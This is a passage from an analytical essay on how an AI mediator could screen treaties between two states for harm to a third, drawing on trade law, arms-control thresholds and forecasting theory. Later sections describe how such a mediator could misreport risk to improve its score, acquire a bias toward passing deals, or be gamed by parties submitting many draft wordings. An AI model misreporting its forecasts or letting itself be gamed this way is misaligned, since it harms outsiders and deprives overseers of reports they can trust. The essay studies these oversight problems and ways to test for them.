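The bigger obstacle is that A and B may not want such a deal. A simulation study, *More (or Less) on Necessarily Welfare-Enhancing Free Trade Areas* (2008), concludes that free trade areas of this kind would probably be unattractive to potential members. A model by Pravin Krishna, described in the survey, suggests why. When two governments open their markets to each other, each country's firms gain customers abroad and lose customers at home, and these gains and losses roughly cancel out. Firms in both countries can gain by taking sales from an outsider, so governments that care about their firms' profits are more likely to accept a deal the more trade it diverts. A mediator that insisted on fixed trade with outsiders would often be asking A and B to give up what their exporters had lobbied for.

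### Asking only whether barriers rise

Governments adopted a weaker rule. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, normally requires members to treat one another's goods equally. Article XXIV makes an exception for customs unions and free trade areas, but each member of a free trade area must keep its tariffs and other trade rules no higher or more restrictive for outsiders than they were before.

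The deal between A and B meets this condition because A charges a 20% tariff on C's parts both before and after the deal. C still loses 40 of its 100 sales because A removed the tariff for B. The article's condition concerns barriers, and trade diversion can occur without any new barrier.

For a customs union, the comparison covers tariffs "on the whole", using averages weighted by past imports. A and B could therefore raise the tariff on machine parts if they cut enough other tariffs. If they had promised a lower rate on those parts, they would also have to negotiate compensation.

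The drafters knew that outsiders might lose trade. WTO's *Article XXIV*, a guide to the provision and its history, records a negotiator's remark in 1946 that customs unions were desirable if they did not put outside countries at a disadvantage compared with their earlier trade. That is close to Kemp and Wan's standard. When other governments examined the European Economic Community in 1957, its six members argued that a union meeting the article's detailed conditions automatically satisfied its general purpose. Most of the governments in the group examining the tariffs disagreed. A 1994 understanding says that members should avoid harming others' trade "to the greatest possible extent", which is more demanding than the tariff comparison but much harder to apply.

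Article XXIV prevents some harmful deals. Members have to remove barriers on substantially all their trade with each other, so A and B couldn't free only the products in which B would take orders away from C. But Mrázová, Vines and Zissimos (2012), in *Is the GATT/WTO's Article XXIV Bad?*, find in a theoretical model that although the rule lowers trade barriers for any given set of customs unions, it can encourage countries to form a different set that leaves more trade facing barriers.

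Even a test based on published tariffs needs someone to apply it. An old WTO committee report lists 141 agreements under examination. The factual work was complete for 49 of them, but members had made no progress on finishing the reports. In the minutes of a later discussion, a delegate warned that the slightest doubt would probably lead some WTO member to block a consensus.

### A test for troop movements

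The security equivalent of Article XXIV would be a rule that the deal must not bring A's troops nearer to C. A has four divisions facing C, so the rule might limit A to four divisions within 100 kilometres of C's border after the deal. Satellites can help check this, and C's government doesn't have to reveal what it fears.

The rule would stop A from moving the four surviving divisions from B's border to C's. But it would not cover divisions kept 150 kilometres away, new aircraft or B's weaker interest in defending C. The 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel would probably have passed a similar test, since it didn't move Israeli troops toward Lebanon. A rule about troops moving closer also wouldn't have flagged the risk of the killings in Colombia's former FARC strongholds, which followed a ceasefire.

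A stricter rule, modeled on Kemp and Wan, could require A's ability to attack C to stay the same. Suppose that while B was hostile, A could have used five divisions against C: the four already there and one from B's border. After the deal, A has eight divisions and needs to keep only one facing B, so it could use seven. To get back to five, it would have to disband two more. This resembles cutting the tariff on C's parts, because in both cases keeping the same policy toward C isn't enough to leave C where it was.

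C's sales are in the customs records, but the figure of five is a judgement about how many divisions A's generals would have dared to move. If they would have moved three from B's border, A could already have used seven against C and wouldn't have to disband any more.

### Approving a deal for a trial period

The mediator could also approve the deal for a fixed period, track named indicators, and make its further help depend on them. It could adapt a procedure from Article XXIV, which lets countries make an interim agreement on the way to a customs union or free trade area if they supply a plan and a schedule, normally of no more than ten years. Other members can recommend changes, and the parties may not keep the agreement in force if they refuse to make those changes. The procedure is meant to ensure that the parties complete the union or free trade area, but a mediator could use similar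 terms to check for harm to outsiders.

The deal between A and B might say that the tariff cuts and troop withdrawals lapse after 12 months unless both governments renew them. The mediator could promise to support renewal only if A has kept no more than four divisions near C, and if C's sales of exposed goods to A have held up compared with its sales of goods that the deal doesn't affect. The expiry date has to be in the treaty, since the mediator can't cancel a treaty.

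#### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it can be better to keep a decision open. A government that waits to build on wild land can still build next year, but once it builds, it can't restore the land if people turn out to value it more.

To apply this to the deal, suppose there is a 12% chance that it is harmful. A harmless deal brings benefits of 10 a year for two years. A harmful one causes a net loss of 100, whether A and B sign it this year or next. The expected value of signing a permanent deal now is

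0.88 × 20 − 0.12 × 100 = 5.6

Never signing is worth 0, so a mediator that considered only these two options would approve the deal. But suppose waiting a year would reveal whether the deal is harmful. The mediator would then approve only a harmless deal, with one year of benefits left. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.88 × 10 = 8.8, which is 3.2 more than signing now.

All of the 8.8 comes from learning. If the mediator learned nothing, signing next year would be worth 8.8 − 12 = −3.2, so it would refuse, and waiting would be worth 0. Economists call this gain from delay "quasi-option value", according to the OECD. The gain requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

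Now suppose A and B try the deal for a year. They avoid steps they can't reverse, so a harmless deal brings 8 in the trial year instead of 10. A harmful one does 15 of lasting damage before it lapses. If the indicators are always right, the trial is worth

0.88 × 18 − 0.12 × 15 ≈ 14.0

Real indicators make mistakes. The last column below assumes that they catch 80% of harmful deals and wrongly condemn 20% of harmless ones.

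| Option | Indicators always right | Indicators often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign for good now | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Try the deal for a year, then decide | 14.0 | 10.2 |

With the less accurate indicators, waiting is worse than signing at once, but the trial is still the best of the three. The result depends on how much harm comes early. With perfect indicators, the trial is better than waiting only if less than about 59 of the 100 in harm occurs during the trial year or becomes impossible to stop.

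These figures leave out the possibility of war between A and B, which would also be irreversible. If war would cause a loss of 300, as in the earlier calculation of when to wait, a risk of just over 1% during the year would cancel waiting's advantage over signing. A trial would at least move the armies apart in the meantime.

The trial could also start smaller, with A withdrawing two divisions instead of six. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some conclusions about option value change when the choice is a matter of degree, so the mediator would need to compare several sizes for the first withdrawal.

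#### When a trial fails to protect outsiders

C may not wait for the results. Japan's cabinet resigned five days after the German–Soviet pact, and India signed its treaty with the Soviet Union 25 days after Nixon's announcement. If C makes a similar treaty with D in the first month, letting the deal lapse in the twelfth won't undo that treaty. Letting the deal lapse also won't reopen a factory whose workers have left, or bring back a community leader whom a gang has killed.

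Indicators can also change for reasons unrelated to the deal. In the earlier example, C's annual sales to A ranged from 80 to 120 million over five years without any deal. A rule that ended the trial whenever sales fell 15% below their average would have stopped a harmless deal in one of those years. Comparing C's sales with sales of unaffected goods would remove some of this noise, but there is no such comparison for C's fears.

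The parties and outsiders can influence the indicators too. A can keep its divisions away from C for 12 months, then move them in the thirteenth. If the mediator counts C's call-up of reservists as a sign of harm, C can end the deal by calling them up.

A short trial may also understate the effect of a permanent deal. B's manufacturers won't build a new factory to serve A if the tariff could return within a year, so C may lose few orders during the trial and many more afterwards. For the same reason, A might refuse to destroy its fortifications facing B under a deal that could lapse, and both governments might then reject the trial and sign a permanent deal without the mediator.

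Someone also has to do the follow-up. The WTO expects members to report on their trade agreements after putting them into effect, but no member submitted a report in 2013, according to the WTO committee's report for that year. The committee discussed a mock report instead.

### Writing deals to fit the rule

With a published limit, A and B know what they may do before they start drafting, and C can see whether they stayed within it. But A and B can write a deal that falls just inside the limit and does almost as much harm as one just outside it.

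Companies do this with mergers. American law requires them to notify the authorities before completing deals above a certain size. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* finds about 40% more mergers than expected just below the thresholds. The contracts for these mergers tend to include terms that make it easier to assign the deal a lower value, such as jobs for the target company's managers and payments that depend on later events. The buyers' and their competitors' prices and profit margins rose afterwards, which suggests that customers paid more because some deals avoided scrutiny.

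Wollmann (2019) found in *Stealth Consolidation* that after the United States abruptly raised the threshold, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes virtually all of the rise to firms responding to the weaker scrutiny. Berger, De Angelis and Grullon (2023) find that some companies also hold back their growth to stay small enough for an unscreened takeover.

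Deals below a threshold can cause harm even when nobody has gamed it. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) looked at unreported mergers whose size the companies probably hadn't manipulated. Competition still fell, and these companies later spent less on research than companies whose mergers were reported. A threshold can be in the wrong place, and a mediator that looked only for suspicious drafting would miss this.

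#### Exercises with 12,700 troops

States have similar reasons to stay below a limit. The Vienna Document, an agreement among European and other states, requires a country to invite foreign observers to military exercises with more than 13,000 troops. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, the host must brief the observers, let them talk to soldiers and allow flights over the exercise. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part in their Zapad-2017 exercise. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017), from a British defence think tank, says they chose that figure to avoid observers.

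The number of troops who took part is disputed. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021* estimates about 100,000. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) argues that the true number was almost certainly lower than Western reports first claimed. The total depends partly on what counts as one exercise. According to the Kyiv Independent, Western observers say that Russia has split large drills into smaller ones to avoid the requirement. Another RUSI article says that Russia announced 8,000 troops for a 2008 exercise and that official Russian sources later gave the number as 15,000.

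A number below the limit doesn't prove evasion, however. In 2025 Belarus cut the next Zapad exercise to below a Vienna Document threshold and moved it, saying it wanted to ease tensions. It still planned to invite observers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad 2025 Joint Military Exercise*. A mediator looking only at the troop number couldn't have distinguished this from an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

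A and B could treat the 100-kilometre rule the same way. A might station its divisions 101 kilometres from C, or split them into brigades and claim the rule doesn't mention brigades. It could also store tanks near the border and keep the crews elsewhere.

#### Adding judgement

American merger rules include a clause meant to prevent avoidance, under which a transaction's purpose and substance matter more than its form. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a recent dispute about the clause. Nvidia licensed the technology of the chip maker Groq and agreed to hire its key employees, but didn't buy the company, and apparently neither firm notified the authorities. In March 2026 two senators suggested that Nvidia might have broken the clause. Deciding whether it did requires judging why the companies chose this structure,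 which is harder than checking a price against a limit.

A mediator could add a similar clause and examine any deal that seems designed to get around its published tests. This would make 101 kilometres less attractive to A. But A and B would no longer know in advance whether their deal would pass, and C would find it harder to tell whether the mediator had been fair.

Judgement is usually harder to game than a fixed limit, but it may not be when the parties can consult an AI mediator as often as they like. Suppose the real risk to C is 20%, above the threshold of 17%, and the mediator's estimate varies with the wording of the draft by a standard deviation of 5 points. If A and B try 20 wordings and the errors are independent, the lowest estimate will average about 11%. They can submit that version, and the deal will pass although its terms haven't changed. The mediator could reduce this problem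 by limiting the number of drafts it assesses, or by averaging its estimates for all drafts with the same terms.

### What each rule leaves to forecasting

| Rule | Harm to outsiders that it catches | What still needs a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with outsiders stays fixed | Lost sales, including those from trade diversion | How C's trade would have grown without the deal |
| Barriers to outsiders don't rise | New or higher tariffs on C's goods | Trade diversion |
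| No troops move nearer to C | Redeployment to C's border | Use of distant troops, new weapons, C's response, violence in places that troops leave |
| Approval for a trial period | Harm that appears early and stops when the deal lapses | Reactions to the announcement, delayed or permanent harm, and whether the deal caused what the indicators show |

None of these rules deals well with alliances. The mediator could require B to keep its defence treaty with C, and anyone could check that the treaty was still in force. But the mediator would have to forecast whether B would still send troops if A attacked C, and C's safety may depend more on that than on where A's divisions are.

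## Whether anyone can check the mediator's screening

Even with fixed rules, C has to rely on some of the mediator's forecasts, such as whether B would still send troops. C's government has good reason to rely on them if others can test the mediator's screening and the mediator gains nothing by misreporting what it finds, but neither condition is easy to meet.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

After the mediator decides, outsiders can observe only part of what they need to judge the decision:

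| | The deal would seriously harm outsiders | The deal would not seriously harm outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator passes it and the parties sign | People see the harm, but not whether it would have happened anyway. | People see no serious harm, or harm that had another cause. |
| The mediator blocks it and the parties give up | Nobody sees the harm that the mediator prevented. | Nobody sees the peace and trade that the parties lost. |

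If A and B give up, their armies stay on the border whether the mediator was right or wrong. A mediator could block every deal and claim that each was dangerous, and no event would prove it wrong.

If A and B sign anyway, everyone can see what happens, but such deals don't show how often the abandoned ones would have caused harm. Governments that sign over a mediator's objections may differ from those that give up, and they may change the terms first.

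Deals the mediator approves leave more evidence than deals it rejects, but people can still disagree about what that evidence means. If a border war follows a deal, C will blame the deal, and the mediator can reply that the war would have happened anyway. Whether a deal led to war is also still an open question for the Lebanon war of 1982.

### How many deals a clean record needs

Suppose everyone could agree on which passed deals had seriously harmed outsiders. If a fraction r of passed deals cause such harm, and the deals are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any r that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. For 30 deals,

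(1 − r)³⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.095

| Passed deals, none harmful | Highest rate of harm that the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After 30 harmless deals, almost one in ten of the deals the mediator passes could still harm outsiders. That is close to the rate before any screening in the earlier example of a hundred deals. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 passed deals with none harmful, or about 470 with one harmful.

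A good mediator could easily fail this test. In the earlier example, 2.7% of the deals that passed the screen were harmful, so a mediator using that screen would have a 44% chance of getting through 30 deals without a harmful one.

A mediator that handles ten deals a year would need 30 years to reach 300. The developer would replace the model many times in that period, and an old model's record is weak evidence about a new one. The deals also wouldn't be independent, because one regional war could turn several harmless treaties into harmful ones at once.

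A low rate of harm also doesn't show that the screening caused it, since the mediator may have received only safe deals. Testers could check this by randomly assigning each deal to either this mediator or one that doesn't screen. They would need about 170 passed deals from each mediator to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 2.7% from one of 10% at the usual significance level.

### Scoring forecasts that guide a decision

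Testers could learn faster by scoring the mediator's probabilities, since one deal can produce forecasts about dozens of events. A standard scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards a forecaster for stating its real beliefs as long as the forecast doesn't affect which outcome people get to see, but the mediator's forecast does affect this.

Suppose the mediator believes that C has a 12% chance of serious harm with the deal and a 2% chance without it. It has published a rule to block any deal that adds more than 17 percentage points to that risk. If it reports both figures honestly, it passes the deal, and its expected Brier score is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. If it claims that the risk with the deal is 30%, it blocks the deal. Testers then can't score the false 30%, only the 2% forecast for a world without the deal, which has an expected score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Lower scores are better,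 so the mediator improves its expected score by lying.

Other common scoring rules have the same flaw. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites Othman and Sandholm's proof that a decision-maker who relies on one forecaster can't be sure of finding and taking the option it prefers if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which one counts as harm.

A panel of experts can have an even stronger motive to mislead. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The manager pays experts for improving on the current forecasts, which are 60% for the first developer and 80% for the second. One expert believes the first figure should be 70% and the second is already right. She can earn money only by correcting the first figure, and only if the manager hires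 the first developer. She therefore does better by claiming that the second developer is incompetent, so that the manager hires the first, who is the worse candidate.

#### Why honest scoring needs a lottery

Chen and colleagues prove that a market like this can always reward honesty only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. If the manager will certainly not hire the second developer, two experts who disagree only about that developer will expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment can give both of them a reason to tell the truth.

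With a lottery, the manager can divide each score by the probability of the decision that produced it. To apply this to the mediator, suppose it carries out its rule 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. If it reports honestly, its average penalty is

0.95 × (0.1056 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.0196 / 0.05) ≈ 0.125

The probabilities cancel, so the mediator can't gain by changing the decision. If it reports 30% instead of 12%, its average penalty rises to about 0.158.

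Governments would find it very hard to accept random reversals of one correct treaty decision in twenty. Rarer reversals make the scores more extreme. If the mediator departs from its rule once in a thousand deals, testers must multiply the score for that deal by 1,000, and that single outcome can outweigh all the others. Chen and colleagues show that the most the decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest chance of choosing any decision approaches zero.

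To weight the scores correctly, testers would also need the probability that A and B sign, with or without the mediator's help, but they don't know that probability. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, it is unclear whether anyone can estimate such weights without bias.

Limiting the lottery to borderline deals would add less expected loss. With the earlier losses of 100 for passing a harmful deal and 20 for blocking a harmless one, a deal with a 15% risk of harm has an expected loss of 15 if the mediator passes it and 17 if it blocks it. Deciding by coin toss would give an expected loss of 16, only 1 more than passing it. But testers would have no comparison for deals outside the borderline range, and a mediator could avoid the lottery by reporting a risk outside that range.

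#### Two ways to avoid the lottery

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* describes a payment for a single forecaster that depends on how well the decision turns out. The mediator's operators could score it by the benefits and losses to everyone, including outsiders. The mediator would have no reason to steer anyone toward a worse decision. But it would get the same score for reporting a 1% risk as for reporting 16%, because it would pass the deal in either case.

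The operators could add a bonus for accuracy, but it would have to be smaller than the difference in value between the two decisions. Otherwise, the mediator might again choose the decision that is easier to predict. For a borderline deal, that difference is close to zero, so the bonus would be too small to matter. The bonus also couldn't reward accuracy about the option the mediator didn't choose.

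Another approach uses several forecasters who report at the same time. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that, under some technical conditions, they can have a reason to be honest without a lottery. None of them knows what the others will say, so to each of them every option has some chance of being chosen. This wouldn't work with several copies of the same model, since each copy could probably guess what the others would report.

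### Comparing the mediator with a rival

C might trust a second system more than the mediator, and ask which of the two understands the situation better. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem using a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. One of them knows everything the other knows, and more. The public sees every decision and recommendation, but sees the results of only the government's decisions.

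Honest advice may not be enough to reveal who knows more. In one of Babichenko's examples, adapted here to treaties, the mediator and its rival each recommend whatever they think is best:

| Share of deals | Mediator | Rival | Chance the deal would go well, if the rival knows more | Chance the deal would go well, if the mediator knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Blocks | Says block | 0% | 40% |
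| One third | Blocks | Says pass | 80% | 40% |
| One third | Passes | Says pass | 80% | 80% |

The two explanations differ only for deals the mediator blocks. The public sees that passed deals go well 80% of the time, which fits both explanations, so even an endless series of deals wouldn't show which one is correct.

Babichenko then assumes that both sides care only about winning the comparison. He mainly considers tests that score each decision and average the scores. If the two sides choose at the same time, such a test can identify which side knows more. With two options, the decision-maker's score for each decision is the value of the result if the two choices match, and minus that value if they don't.

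This test encourages bad decisions. If everyone knows that passing a deal is worth 9 and blocking it is worth 1, a good mediator should pass it. But a mediator that always passed would be easy to predict, and the rival could avoid matching it, so the mediator's best strategy under the test is to pass the deal only a tenth of the time. Babichenko proves that with two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee a larger share of the benefit of good decisions than the half that tossing a coin would achieve.

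If one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, no averaging test works in general. The exception is when everyone already knows the result of one option, such as blocking a deal. A test then works if the rival chooses first. The mediator can win by passing exactly those deals on which it knows the rival is wrong, including harmful deals that the rival recommended. It would then expose the rival's mistake at C's expense. If the mediator chooses first, the test fails because the rival can't prove that a blocked deal was safe.

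More complicated tests can do better. When both sides choose at the same time, the public could make the comparison only on decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results on the rest. These test decisions become rarer over time, so they do little damage in the long run. But this method relies on an endless series of decisions, and the first 100 treaties would include only ten test decisions.

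Babichenko's most practical suggestion is to ask both the mediator and its rival to forecast the results of the decision actually taken. The one with more information will make smaller errors on average. Easy questions don't favour the mediator, because the rival answers them too. This test could show C which system better predicts troop movements and trade after a decision, but not whether the blocked deals would have been harmful.

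### Warnings that change what happens

Publishing forecasts makes them easier to check, but it can also change the events they predict. Suppose the mediator estimates the risk that A will attack C within a year, and C will arm if the published figure is above 20%. The risk is 5% if C arms and 30% if it doesn't, so any figure the mediator publishes will be wrong.

The mediator can't publish a correct figure. If it puts the risk of attack at 30%, C arms and the risk falls to 5%. If it says 5%, C does nothing and the risk is 30%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* gives a similar example, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads governments to prevent the rise. If C arms and no attack follows, A can call the warning a false alarm, and the mediator can say the warning prevented the attack.

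A warning can also make itself come true. Suppose A responds to C's new troops with more of its own, so that the risk is 30% if C arms and 5% if it doesn't. Either forecast would be correct once published, because a forecast of 30% would lead C to arm and a forecast of 5% wouldn't. Testing the forecast's accuracy therefore couldn't show whether the mediator had discovered a danger or created it.

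The paper's remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each response. In the first case, the mediator could say the risk is 5% if C arms and 30% if it doesn't. Both figures stay correct whatever C decides, as long as C's decision is the only way the forecast affects the risk. If A also reads the warning and moves its troops before C is ready, the mediator must also include A's response.

These separate forecasts bring back the scoring problem. As *Joint Scoring Rules* points out, a forecaster can misreport the consequences of one action to make someone choose another. A mediator that found C's peaceful behaviour hard to predict could exaggerate the danger of not arming. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* corrects for some situations being harder to predict than others, but for yes-or-no events its correction needs at least two observed outcomes for each action, and C faces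 this decision only once.

### Whether the mediator has a reason to mislead

In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade Argentine leaders to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell the head of the military government, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was accurate, but Galtieri dismissed it, answering, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

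Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes this failure to Haig's motives. Haig sympathised with Britain and wanted Argentina to leave, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if Britain had been bluffing. During NATO's bombing campaign in 1999, by contrast, Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin visited Belgrade, and Russian officials warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that he could believe the warning because Russia was on Serbia's side and had no reason to exaggerate.

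Kydd argues that neutrality isn't enough to make a mediator credible. A mediator who only wants to prevent war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, even if that isn't true, because both may then make concessions. The warning is therefore uninformative, like A's claim that the deal is harmless.

The same argument applies when a mediator tells C that a deal is safe. Suppose a developer earns 10 for every deal its system helps conclude, and loses 40 if someone proves that the deal seriously harmed outsiders. If only half of such harm is ever proven, the developer gains on average by passing any deal with a risk below 50%, since at that risk the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10. The threshold in the earlier example was far lower, at 17%. A system trained on the number of agreements it produces could acquire the same bias without anyone intending it.

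#### A mediator owned by an interested state

A state that owns the mediator might favour one side. Suppose 10% of deals are harmful, and compare two biased systems:

| System | Harmful deals passed | Harmless deals passed | Risk of harm after a pass | Risk of harm after a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by a friend of A and B | 80% | 100% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Owned by a friend of C | 5% | 60% | 0.9% | 21% |

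C learns a lot when its friend's system passes a deal, and almost nothing when the other system does. A and B should take a refusal from their own friend's system very seriously. These numbers illustrate Kydd's argument that advice is most convincing when it goes against the adviser's known preference. But A and B choose the mediator, and they have little reason to choose C's friend. Boutilier's compensation payments wouldn't help much, because a government could easily conceal how much the deal is worth to it.

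#### Replies to Kydd

Kydd's article covers only one part of a mediator's work, telling the parties how willing their opponents are to fight. He also acknowledges the objection that, in his Russian example, Russia may no longer have shared Serbia's aims by then and the threat of invasion may not have mattered.

Fey and Ramsay (2010) argue in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that whether a mediator has independent information matters more than whether it is biased. If the mediator knows only what the parties tell it, they have the same reason to lie to it as to each other. In their example, a state that would suffer greatly in a war gets 40% more of the disputed territory by pretending it would suffer little. The state would tell the truth to a mediator that couldn't credibly pass it on, but the information would then be of no use.

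Fey and Ramsay contrast this with the US envoy Robert Gates, who brought American intelligence and war-game results to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. When they re-examined data on past disputes, they found that mediators who only passed on information, without a source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. An AI mediator with its own satellite images and customs records could therefore be more useful than one that only interviewed A, B and C.

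They also note that in their example, an unbiased mediator with its own information can be believed if it has no preference between war and peace. This suggests paying the mediator's operators the same fee whether it passes or blocks a deal. The operators might still hope for more work from A and B, as the factories' auditors in Gujarat did, so outsiders should have a say in who hires them.

Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democratic governments face worse consequences at home if they deceive people as mediators, because their media are more likely to expose it. But reputation deters only lies that someone might discover. If a mediator falsely says that a deal is dangerous and A and B abandon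 it, no later event will expose the lie.

The mediator in the experiment with strong and weak players follows a rule that sometimes lets the parties fight, to keep them honest. Kydd objects that such a mediator is really an automaton, and that a real one who wanted peace wouldn't let a war happen after learning how to prevent it. An AI mediator might have an advantage here because software could follow the rule anyway, but A and B would have to believe that its operators wouldn't override it.

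### What outsiders can check

#### Tests on past deals

Researchers could give the mediator old treaties whose consequences it hasn't read about, since a famous case would partly test its memory. Recently opened archives might supply some. If the mediator flagged eight of ten harmful treaties, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Ten treaties would therefore be enough to identify a very poor screener, but too few to confirm a very good one.

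Historians would also have to decide which treaties caused the harm that followed. Simulated negotiations avoid that problem, because researchers can run each one with and without the deal. But the results would show how well the mediator predicts a deal's effects in the simulation, which may be much simpler than the region around A and B.

#### Sealed forecasts

Before A and B sign, the mediator could write down its forecasts and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. When it releases the text later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody changed the forecasts. The text must include some random characters, or people could work out a short forecast before its release by computing the code for every percentage from 0 to 100. The mediator must also publish a fingerprint for exactly one set of forecasts per deal, so that it can't prepare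 several sets and reveal the most accurate one.

Sealing the forecast would stop the mediator from rewriting it and keep the forecast itself from prompting C to arm. If A and B gave up on a deal, outsiders could check the mediator's forecast of what would happen without one. But they couldn't check that forecast and the forecast of what would happen with the deal for the same deal. If the sealed forecast contained a serious warning, C would learn of it too late, so sealing suits routine forecasts better than urgent ones.

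#### Several independent systems

C, A and a neutral university could each run a separate system on the same evidence and seal the answers before comparing them. Differences between the answers would be visible even for a blocked deal, and would show where to look for errors. If one system estimated a 5% risk and another 40%, experts could find out whether the estimates differed over A's troops or over C's response.

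Agreement would be harder to interpret. Suppose each of three systems misses 20% of harmful deals. All three will miss the same harmful deal only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they all make the same mistakes, which would leave C no safer than with one system. Some shared mistakes are likely, as in Payne's crisis simulations. All three would also be wrong if A had given them the same false troop figures.

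#### Inspection

Outsiders could ask to see the mediator's instructions, the rewards its developer used in training, and its contracts with A, B and any owner. Their experts could also repeat the operators' tests with altered evidence. These checks might reveal a payment for each signed deal or an instruction to favour one side. But nobody can read the billions of numbers in a language model the way they can read a contract, so the mediator could still have a hidden bias that the checks missed.

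Inspectors would also need to know that A and B are using the version of the mediator they examined. Some chips can produce a signed record of the program they are running, which would help if the inspectors trusted the chip's manufacturer. The operators could let inspectors run a fixed number of tests under supervision, and publish how many each government had used, to stop governments from using inspections to find wording that passes the screening.
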